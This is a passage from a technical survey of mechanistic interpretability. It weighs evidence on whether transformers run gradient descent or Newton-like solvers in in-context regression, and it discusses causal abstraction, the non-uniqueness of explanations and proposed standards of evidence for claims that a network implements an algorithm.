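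An approximate method is most plausible for the damped networks, but their small time steps make the test difficult. With light damping and θ at most 0.48, a Taylor expansion through the third power has an error of at most about 0.002, a tenth of the floor in the table. A researcher would need either much more accurate networks or networks trained on damped series with larger time steps.

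## Layer-by-layer evidence: gradient descent or Newton's method in linear regression

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for a method's intermediates inside a transformer but did not test how quickly the error shrank. Researchers can do both for iterative algorithms, which improve an answer step by step, because a transformer's layers also act one after another. They have argued longest about such comparisons in linear regression, where some say transformers use gradient descent and others say they use something closer to Newton's method.

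### In-context linear regression

The task is the regression problem of Kantamneni and colleagues, except that each x is a list of d numbers instead of a single number. The prompt contains n example pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a new input, the query, whose y the network has to predict. Each y is the weighted sum w·x, where the hidden weights w change from prompt to prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network has to work out w from the prompt while its own weights stay fixed.

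*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that a transformer trained on this task with d = 20 was nearly as accurate as least squares. Least squares has no error with 20 or more noiseless examples, because 20 equations determine 20 unknowns. The transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Let X be the matrix with one example input per row, and y the vector of corresponding outputs. The least-squares weights w satisfy Sw = b, where S = XᵀX and b = Xᵀy. Solving for w means inverting S, the matrix counterpart of division. Attention multiplies and adds, and *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent also needs only these operations, because it performs the division implicitly over many steps. This makes it plausible that each layer of a transformer performs one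 step of an iterative solver.

### How fast the two solvers converge

Gradient descent moves w a little in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

w ← w − η(Sw − b),

where η is the learning rate. Subtracting the true solution from both sides shows that each step multiplies the error by I − ηS. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the error therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ. A large η makes the error grow where λ is large, and a small one leaves it almost unchanged where λ is small. With the best compromise, the slowest direction shrinks by

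(κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

per step. Here κ is the condition number of S, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. It is high when the examples vary much more in some directions than in others.

Newton's method, in the version relevant here, improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

M ← 2M − MSM.

The remaining error is R = I − MS. After one Newton iteration it becomes I − 2MS + MSMS, which is R². If S is the number 2 and M starts at 0.25, the successive estimates of 1/2 are 0.25, 0.375, 0.469 and 0.498, with relative errors of 0.5, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0039. Gradient descent with κ = 19 multiplies the error by 0.9 at each step, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.45, 0.405 and 0.365. It needs about 46 steps to reach 0.0039, compared with three for Newton's method.

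The table below lists how many steps each method takes to reduce the error to a thousandth of its original size. Gradient descent uses the best learning rate, and Newton's method starts with M = ηI.

| Condition number of S | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 19 | 66 | 7 |
| 100 | 346 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 16 |

Gradient descent needs on the order of κ·log(1/ε) steps to reach an error of ε, where κ is the condition number, while Newton's method needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε). On well-conditioned data, a network with a few layers could be using either method. On ill-conditioned data, gradient descent can take hundreds of steps, which is more than a 12-layer network can perform if each layer performs only one.

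From the starting points used in the table, k iterations of Newton's method give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent. A single intermediate prediction therefore cannot show which method the network uses, but we can tell the methods apart by how quickly the predictions progress across layers.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

Starting from w = 0, a gradient step on the average squared error gives w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query q is then

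(η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q).

This is a sum of the labels, each weighted by the similarity between its example and the query. An attention layer computes the same sum if it omits softmax, the function that makes attention weights positive and scales them to add up to one. Researchers call this version linear attention. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and η = 0.2, the sum is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The true answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction from 0 to half the correct value.

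The construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). It extends to several layers because changing w has the same effect on the loss as subtracting the resulting change in predictions from the labels. Each layer can therefore leave the inputs unchanged and reduce each label to the part the model does not yet explain.

To test whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with 10 examples of 10 numbers each. On 10,000 new prompts, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step using the best learning rate, and so did their derivatives with respect to the query. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and the gradient step also got worse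 in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, and improved in the same way when the researchers applied them repeatedly with some damping.

Deeper networks did better than gradient descent. Two-layer and five-layer networks had lower errors than two and five gradient steps, and their derivatives no longer matched. Von Oswald and colleagues found a close match with a variant they called GD++, which also changes the inputs at each layer:

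x ← (I − γS)x.

This shrinks the examples along the directions in which they vary most, so the next gradient step works on better-conditioned data. The five-layer comparison used a separately tuned learning rate and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The alignment was then almost perfect, but averaging the trained and constructed weights with the same simple correction now increased the loss. With softmax attention and layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden states, the network matched gradient descent less closely than it did with linear attention.

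### The Alignment Forum critique

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, an Alignment Forum post published by May 2023, accepts the single-layer result but disputes its significance. The title refers to the idea that a transformer updates a model held in its hidden states, or activations, as it reads a prompt. The post argues that equal losses and predictions are only suggestive, because different algorithms can produce them. It gives more weight to the matching derivatives, since two linear models whose derivatives point in the same direction are identical up to scale. But a linear layer can represent few functions, and one gradient step is among them, so the post considers the match almost guaranteed.

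That is partly right. The layer is linear in the query but not in the examples, because the sum above multiplies yᵢ, xᵢ and q together. Training could have combined the examples in other ways. The post also notes that the loss of both methods settled at about 0.2 instead of 0. Agreement on an imperfect answer is better evidence than agreement on a correct one, which any good solver would produce. However, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a later proof that a gradient step is an optimal solution for a single linear-attention layer. We would therefore expect successful training to find it, which implies little about networks with more options.

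The post objects that, for deeper networks, von Oswald and colleagues replaced gradient descent with GD++ after the original hypothesis failed, and that GD++ has free parameters they could adjust until it fitted. It also points out that the derivatives did not fully match in networks with softmax or feed-forward layers, which are the networks people use.

A further objection is that language models differ from the networks Von Oswald and colleagues studied, which were trained specifically for regression, with the whole data set in the prompt. A language model that receives a few questions about capital cities already has the answers in its weights and mainly has to recognise the task, and nothing in that prompt resembles a regression problem. The post is harsher about a paper by Dai and colleagues, who rewrote attention in language models as a "meta-gradient" update. They again leave out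 softmax and do not identify the function whose gradient the model is supposed to follow.

One commenter replied that GD++ closely resembles the ordinary dynamics of gradient descent on linear regression, but called the connection half-formed. Another cited tools that read a prediction from every layer of a language model, where the predictions improve with depth. The post's author answered that this should happen in any layered network, because later layers have more useful features to work with. The author thought a single readout that works at every layer would be better evidence of an iterative method.

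The objection to GD++ is now much weaker. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that GD++, with suitable parameters, needs only on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, the same as Newton's method. So GD++ is a fast solver in its own right and not just an update rule fitted to the network's behaviour. The objections about softmax and language models still apply.

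### Matching layers to Newton iterations

Fu and colleagues used a more ordinary network, a GPT-2 model with 12 layers, eight heads per layer and softmax attention. They trained it on prompts with up to 40 examples of 20 numbers each. To get a prediction from every layer, they froze the network and retrained the final readout for each one. They then ran gradient descent and Newton's method on the same prompts and, for each layer, found how many steps of each method gave the most similar errors.

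From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more iterations of Newton's method. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some individual layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. These two trends are not independent evidence. Since k Newton iterations are equivalent to about 2ᵏ gradient steps, linear growth in the matching number of Newton iterations implies exponential growth in the matching number of gradient steps.

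The test on ill-conditioned data is more decisive. Fu and colleagues gave half the input directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and chose new directions for every prompt so that the network could not store a fixed correction. The transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on evenly spread data. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to match the transformer, or about 170 per layer. This practically rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer.

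The layers also kept pace with BFGS, another fast solver, so the match with Newton's method does not establish that the transformer implements it. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that corrects for differences in curvature between directions. They also prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers, but the trained network must be doing something other than this construction, which uses a different form of attention and would fit only four iterations into 12 layers.

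In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same matching procedure to a nonlinear regression task and compared a 12-layer transformer with five classical solvers. The late layers were about equally similar to all five, because the solvers converge to the same solution. Yan and colleagues conclude that this similarity does not identify the transformer's algorithm.

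They also checked whether the retrained readouts caused the trend. With a randomly initialised network in place of the trained one, the similarity stayed near zero at every layer. When they applied the trained network's own final readout to all the layers, the predictions were noisier in the middle layers but still approached the solution. This second check is close to the test requested in the critical post, although on regression rather than language. The results support the idea that the network refines its predictions gradually, but they don't show which solver it uses.

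Standard transformers also stop behaving like these solvers on unfamiliar data. Multiplying all the labels by ten multiplies the predictions of gradient descent, Newton's method and least squares by ten, so their relative error stays the same. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) changed the distribution of the labels but kept the conditioning of the inputs consistent. A 12-layer transformer generalised poorly compared with gradient descent, which the paper interprets as evidence that the transformer does not run a standard numerical algorithm. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) altered prompts to push a transformer towards a chosen wrong answer. Least squares often gave very different predictions from the transformer on the same prompts, and the difference grew as the target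 answer became more unusual.

### Reading the update rule from the weights

Instead of comparing a network with known solvers, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, derived its update rule from its weights. They trained linear-attention transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix:

[A, C; B, D].

For regression, A contains the example inputs, C their labels and B the query inputs, and the network has to predict D. In the main experiments, A was 18 × 18, and each problem had two queries with two outputs each.

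A linear-attention layer depends on its weights only through two matrix products. One determines how strongly tokens attend to each other, and the other determines what they pass on. Lutz and colleagues pruned the network from eight heads per layer to one, with little effect on its error, then grouped similar weights and removed very small ones. Both products turned out to be almost diagonal, with just three constants per layer. Substituting these into the formula for attention gives

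A ← A − ηρ·AAᵀA and B ← B − ηρ·BAᵀA,

C ← C − γρ·AAᵀC and D ← D − γρ·BAᵀC,

where ρ is 1 divided by the square of A's largest singular value. The second line is a gradient step on the labels and the prediction (up to a sign). The first improves the conditioning of the inputs. With one query and one output, this is GD++.

The derived rule also reproduced the network's hidden states. Over four layers, the mean squared difference was at most 0.00053. This is an error of roughly 0.02 per matrix entry, where entries are typically a few tenths in size. Lutz and colleagues recovered the same rule from networks that split the data between several simulated machines, and from networks whose attention could use only five dimensions at a time. In the five-dimensional case, the rule acts on a random projection of the data.

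The convergence rate follows from the singular values of A. Let r be the smallest divided by the largest, so that r = 1 means perfect conditioning. With η = 1/3, one iteration changes r to

r(3 − r²)/2,

which is the classical Newton–Schulz formula. A small r grows by half at each iteration. Once r is close to 1, the gap g = 1 − r shrinks to about 1.5g², so it roughly squares. Starting from r = 0.001, it takes 16 iterations for r to pass 0.5, but only four more to bring it within 0.01% of 1. With perfect conditioning and γ = 1, a single gradient step then removes all the remaining error. Lutz and colleagues prove that the complete rule needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) iterations, where κ is now the condition number of A.

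The proof covers an idealised version of what the network does. It assumes η = 1/3 and γ = 1, whereas the trained values were about 1 and 1.9. The network also uses a fixed scale for each layer, stored in its weights and matched to the largest values in a typical training batch, instead of calculating A's largest singular value for each prompt. With η = 1 and an exact scale, the first update would completely erase the strongest direction in the data. With the proof's constants, four iterations would raise r only from 0.001 to 0.005, far from the fast final phase, which Lutz and colleagues observed by running the extracted rule for longer on larger matrices.

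They object to calling the rule gradient descent, partly because nobody trained the network to find a parameter such as w, and partly because the conditioning resembles Newton–Schulz. Von Oswald and colleagues had called the same formula a variant of gradient descent, so for linear-attention networks the remaining dispute is largely about the name. Theoretical work also addresses why training finds rules like this. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites a proof that training a looped linear transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly, leads to gradient descent with a correction for the conditioning of the data.

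### Outputs, rates and weights as evidence

Matching outputs are the weakest evidence where the network is most accurate, because all correct solvers agree there. They are more informative when the network and the solver make the same mistakes, as the single linear layer and one gradient step did. Even then, the comparison covers only the inputs the researchers tried, and the altered prompts show how much the network and the solver can differ on other inputs.

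Comparing convergence rates can rule out whole classes of algorithms. Fu and colleagues showed that 12 plain gradient steps could not explain their transformer's accuracy, and they did not need to know how the transformer worked to do so. But the rate depends on how a researcher maps layers to iterations, and many solvers have similar rates. The comparison is therefore better for rejecting hypotheses than for choosing among those that remain. The order of accuracy of a finite difference has the same limitation.

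A rule derived from the weights applies to every input, including untested ones, and predicts where the network will fail. For example, the fixed scale found by Lutz and colleagues implies that prompts with much larger numbers should make the updates overshoot. A researcher can also put the simplified weights back into the network and check that it still works. Such a rule is by far the strongest of the three forms of support, but the small weights that the researcher discards when simplifying might matter on unusual inputs.

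### What unrolling required of the architecture

Lutz and colleagues could multiply out the weights because their networks had no softmax, feed-forward layers or layer normalisation. The networks needed only one attention head per layer, or one per machine when the data were divided among machines. Each token contained both an input and its label, so the network did not have to combine them first. Fu and colleagues' GPT-2 model had none of these simplifications, so the best evidence comes from the networks least like those in practical use.

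Softmax makes the weights much harder to read. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) found little visible structure in a softmax transformer trained to classify examples. They then trained a second version that randomly reordered the features and class labels going into each layer and restored the original order afterwards. This version could not rely on arbitrary coordinates, and its weights were simple enough to yield an update rule. The rule moves the examples and their labels together, and the researchers call gradient descent a misleading description of it. The two networks' predictions agreed closely (R² above 0.98, after averaging over five training runs). But because the rule was read from the second network, the claim that the original also uses it rests on similar behaviour, which is the weaker kind of evidence.

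Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, did the same for linear systems with 15 unknowns, using random rotations instead of reordering. Two constants per layer reproduced the trained network's predictions with an R² above 0.98. The median condition number of XXᵀ fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. The error changed from layer to layer differently than it does in gradient descent or conjugate gradient, another standard solver. The softmax network therefore also improves the conditioning of its data, but by a different rule from the linear network's. These networks still had no feed-forward layers.

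The same approach could provide direct evidence that a network computes a finite difference. To apply a fixed stencil, a linear-attention network that receives sample times and values must have attention scores that depend only on the times, and the transmitted values must carry the samples. If the trained weights had this form, multiplying them out would give the stencil without a probe. Random reordering would not help with a softmax network, because the slope depends on the order of the samples. Adding the same random constant to every sample, the remedy for rounded inputs, might help, but it would remove far less of the arbitrariness in the weights than a random rotation does.

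## Theory: can the evidence single out one algorithm?

Reading a stencil from a network's weights would show which function the network computes, but not which of several equivalent programs it uses. For the central difference, these programs include subtracting the outer samples, averaging the one-sided slopes and fitting a parabola. All three give the same slope for any evenly spaced samples, but their intermediate values differ, as the table below shows for h = 1 and samples 1, 2 and 5.

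| Program | Intermediates for samples 1, 2, 5 | Slope | Slope of t² at t = 0, from samples at −0.1, 0 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the outer samples | Outer difference: 4 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Average the one-sided slopes | Backward slope: 1; forward slope: 3 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Fit a parabola | Parabola 2 + 2s + s², where s is the time from the middle sample | 2 | 0 |

### Which differences matter

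Some differences between programs are not worth testing. For example, dividing each sample by 2h before the subtraction rather than after changes only the rounding. Differences in intermediate values matter more, partly because later layers can use those values for other computations. The coefficient of s² in the parabola is half the acceleration, so a network that fits parabolas could also use that coefficient to predict acceleration.

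Intermediate values also affect the output on unfamiliar inputs. The natural extensions of the three programs to unevenly spaced samples give different answers, shown in the last column of the table. The correct slope is 0, which the averaging program would give if it weighted the backward slope by 2/3 and the forward slope by 1/3. A network that computes both slopes could therefore adapt to this spacing by changing two weights, but one that keeps only the outer difference no longer has the middle sample it would need.

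If a network accepts unevenly spaced samples and their times, a researcher can use them to tell the programs apart. Otherwise, the researcher has to look inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. All three programs would be behaviourally faithful to a network that computes a central difference from evenly spaced samples.

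### Causal abstraction and state swapping

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for intermediate steps to match. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define when a network implements an algorithm. They describe both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from others. A map then assigns a part of the network's state to each variable of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

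- change the network's state, run the network, and translate the result into the algorithm's variables;
- translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm.

Researchers usually use interchange interventions, or state swaps, to test whether a network implements a known algorithm. These interventions copy part of the hidden state from a run on a source input into a run on a base input.

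Suppose we hypothesize that a network averages the two one-sided slopes. With h = 1, the base samples are 1, 2 and 5, and the source samples are 4, 2 and 3.

| | Backward slope | Forward slope | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Source | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Base with the source's backward slope | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Base with the source's forward slope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher picks out the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the backward slope and copies it from one run to the other. If the hypothesis is right, the network outputs 0.5. If the copied part has no effect, the output stays at 2. If the copied part holds the whole outer difference, the output becomes −0.5. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer.

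Trained networks rarely keep such a quantity in a single neuron. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the hidden state into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search trains the map by gradient descent so that the swaps make the network produce the algorithm's outputs. A map trained this way has more freedom than the reverse probes in the oscillator study, which Kantamneni and colleagues fitted without using the network's output.

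### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". They counted 56 such formulas within their limit on depth.

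When two of these algorithms were tested on the network, 159 mappings passed every swap test. These included mappings for both algorithms, so the tests could not single out one.

They also searched in the other direction, starting with circuits, the parts of the network that compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits and looked for ways to interpret each one's neurons as logic gates. Each circuit had an average of 536 interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

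Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of successful mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

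Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. They leave open whether this matters, since an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being the only one. They suggest stricter criteria and several kinds of test for researchers who want uniqueness, but doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, because a completely different explanation may need only one more neuron.

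The totals somewhat overstate the number of distinct algorithms, because they count the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a separate explanation. Both XOR algorithms succeed however the explanations are counted. Binary outputs also make the swap tests easy to pass, since an arbitrary answer is right about half the time. A derivative can take many values, so an arbitrary mapping would rarely produce exactly 0.5 in the example above. But a mapping trained by gradient descent to produce 0.5 could still pass.

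### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, that each possible output has at least one hidden state that produces it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, which is true of numbers stored in a computer.

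The first two assumptions explain why the result holds. Because a hidden state identifies its input, the map can act as a look-up table. For each swap, it can look up the output that the algorithm requires and select a hidden state that produces it. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the selected state into an output.

Such maps might exist in theory but be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. In one task, a network is given two pairs of objects and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With flexible maps, the interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even for small networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

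In another task, language models had to name the person who receives something in a short story. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally.

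The flexible maps had low accuracy when the test stories used names absent from the maps' training data, as one would expect of a look-up table. For one algorithm in the matching task, no type of map exceeded about 50% accuracy. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will work on new inputs.

### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's answer

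Philosophers had a version of this problem long before neural networks became common. According to Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states.

The argument relies on our being free to choose which physical states count as which states of the automaton. Suppose an automaton passes through the states A, B and A. A rock changes slightly all the time, so it is in three different physical states, r₁, r₂ and r₃, at three successive moments. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂", the rock has run the automaton. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Putnam used the argument against the theory that having a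 mind consists in running the right computation, because on that theory rocks would have minds too.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails because implementation requires more than a match with one sequence of states. The mapping must also hold for what the system would have done in other circumstances. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives multiplication as an example. A system that matches 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion does not multiply unless it would also have given the right answers for other numbers. Chalmers also requires the system to divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. An arbitrary relabelling of a rock's states satisfies neither requirement.

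Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the sequence of states that a program passes through in a particular run. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses a similar claim to argue against computational theories of consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies that interpreting a system as a computer is different from the system implementing a computation, since implementation depends on how the system's later states respond to interventions.

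A match with a single run is not enough to show that a neural network implements an algorithm, and researchers can test further by rerunning the network on other inputs and changing its internal states. Swap tests are a practical form of Chalmers's requirement. But Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter's theorem is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because the complicated maps give the right answers for all the swaps as well as the original runs, and such a map exists for every algorithm. Chalmers's requirement therefore answers the rock example but does not by itself single out an algorithm in a network.

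### The reply of Geiger, Harding and Icard

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion under a minimal definition of implementation, which is relative to a class of permitted maps. If the maps are unrestricted, almost every sufficiently large network implements every algorithm for its task. However, they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm is a good explanation.

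Their example uses two circuits for the matching task. One checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and it also checks the first pair but never uses the result. Suitably recoding the second circuit's variables turns it into the first. But changing a variable in the recoded version requires replacing a whole rule of the original circuit instead of setting one value. Geiger and colleagues think we are right to feel that the second circuit's success has a different explanation.

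For them, the difference is that a good explanation lets us predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. For instance, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the two-step method, we would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. A complicated map fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour maps that reflect how the system stores information, and expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks.

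This is a convincing answer to look-up tables, since the maps that failed on unfamiliar names would also fail as predictions. It helps less with algorithms that agree on all inputs. If a network accepts only evenly spaced samples, all three programs for the central difference always predict the same outputs. They might still lead to different predictions about how easily the network learns uneven spacing, but predictions about training are harder to test.

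### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the maps to linear functions prevents them from acting as general look-up tables, but does not prevent every false match. Suppose a hidden state holds two numbers. One is the backward slope b, which no later layer uses. The other is the finished central difference s, which the network outputs. A researcher can define a new coordinate

f = 2s − b,

which equals the forward slope on every ordinary input. Since s = (b + f)/2, swapping b while holding f fixed changes s exactly as the averaging program requires. In the earlier example, the output moves from 2 to 0.5. The network passes every swap test for a program it does not use.

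Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found this problem in real language models. A parasite feature combines a direction in the hidden state that distinguishes the inputs (b in the example above) with an unrelated direction that changes the output (s). In one experiment, they deliberately looked for a nonsensical rule in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, and a linear map made the model appear to follow it.

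Their arithmetic example is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When a person adds 27 and 64, the ones digits sum to 11 and a 1 carries to the tens. The researchers looked for this carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. When they used a suitable linear map to swap in a state from a sum without a carry, the answer changed from 91 to 81, as the textbook method predicts. But when they deleted the two dimensions they had found with the map, the model still added with 98.8% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the model did not rely on those dimensions, but not proof, because networks can compensate for deleted parts.

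Deletion would also expose the false match in the derivative example. Setting b to zero should change a true averaging network's output from 2 to 1.5, but here the output stays at 2. Allowing only rotations, which keep perpendicular directions perpendicular, also helps. If b and s lie along perpendicular directions of equal scale, no rotation makes the swaps match the averaging program. However, the 2026 paper also proves that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

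### Asking whether two networks share an algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, instead of searching for a named algorithm. An interpretation is a description of a network's algorithm at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

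Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva approximate them with variants of each network, made by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure how well a linear function can convert one network's hidden states into another's. If two networks share an interpretation, a variant of the first should be about as similar to the second as it is to the first.

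A test of the method used transformers built to implement known algorithms. Each transformer decided whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test covered six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 transformers for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The hidden states distinguished the algorithms even though the outputs hardly could, since every transformer was at least 96% accurate.

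The method could compare a trained network with hand-built networks for each way of computing a derivative, but it would work poorly for the most similar algorithms. A layer that holds the three samples and a layer that holds the two one-sided slopes and the middle sample are linear functions of each other, so a measure based on linear similarity would not distinguish them.

Sun and Toneva also show why a claim about which algorithm a network implements has to state its level of detail. Any network has a trivial one-step interpretation, which computes the output from the input. That interpretation is always correct and rules out nothing. At the other extreme, a description that includes every weight applies only to that network.

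### Restrictions on the map, the inputs and the rivals

A claim about an algorithm becomes meaningful again if the tests can reject it. The map is the most important thing to restrict. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which recodings are safe when each concept has its own block of coordinates. Recoding each block separately and then rearranging the coordinates preserves every abstraction built on those blocks. Any other recoding breaks at least one. Doubling b is therefore safe, but the coordinate 2s − b mixes two blocks and has no such guarantee. The theorem assumes the blocks are known. In a transformer, a researcher could choose them before the test, for instance by treating each attention head's output as a block.

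Even a simple map rests on assumptions. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. It notes that swap tests usually depend on two assumptions, that the chosen components carry the whole effect and that the swap does not activate a dormant pathway. Researchers can test part of this by deleting the supposed intermediate, because a network that relies on the backward slope cannot give the same output without it.

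The inputs must include some that were not used to fit the map. For a derivative, these could be series with new frequencies or slopes. A map that memorised its training examples would probably fail on them, while one that correctly identifies the backward slope should still give the right output after each swap. New inputs do not rule out the coordinate 2s − b, which works on every input, so the map itself must also be restricted.

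Finally, the claim has to specify which alternatives it excludes. "The network computes a central difference, not a least-squares slope" is about the weights on the samples, and all three programs in the first table are consistent with it. "The network averages two one-sided slopes" is a stronger claim because it requires both slopes to be intermediates that the output depends on, which excludes a network that subtracts the outer samples directly. If two programs have the same intermediates and differ only in the order of a multiplication, none of these tests can distinguish them, and for most purposes they are the same algorithm.

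## A standard of evidence for saying that a model implements an algorithm

Researchers do not yet agree on how much evidence it takes to say that a network implements an algorithm. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines, such as running every method on random networks and scrambled labels and reporting the cases where it fails.

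Barez and colleagues propose a more concrete protocol. It checks whether an explanation attributes the behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, and whether it still holds after changes such as a new random seed. It also checks whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. Barez and colleagues give formulas for all of these checks but concede that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. Thresholds are easier to justify for numerical algorithms, because rival algorithms often predict different numbers and a researcher can set the threshold at a fraction of the gap between the predictions.

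*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim instead of the method. Under its scheme, a probe supports only a claim about what can be decoded, and an intervention supports only a claim about what changes the output under the tested conditions.

### Five grades of claim

The table below applies the same principle to numerical algorithms. The grades are a proposal, not an established standard. In the table, X stands for any method with known weights and intermediate values, such as the central difference.

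| Claim | Weakest evidence that suffices | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable:** the trained network makes the slope decodable at some layer. | A probe predicts slopes in series from new equations. It beats the same probe on the current sample alone, on an untrained network, and on slopes shuffled among samples of equal value. | One of these baselines does as well. |
| **Matching output:** the output agrees with X over a stated range. | On new inputs across the range, the output stays within a tolerance of X's answer. The tolerance is smaller than the gap between X and each named rival. | A repeatable disagreement above the tolerance, anywhere in the range. |
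| **Matching stencil:** the effective stencil is that of X. | Nudging each sample in turn gives X's weights on several unlike signals and at two or more step sizes. Doubling the nudge doubles the response. | A clear weight on a sample outside the stencil, or weights that change with the signal. |
| **Used intermediate:** an internal state carries X's intermediate, and the output depends on it. | On new inputs, swapping the intermediate moves the output to the value X predicts. Swapping in an equal intermediate from a different series changes nothing, and deleting the intermediate spoils the output. | The output survives the deletion, or equal intermediates from different series change it. |
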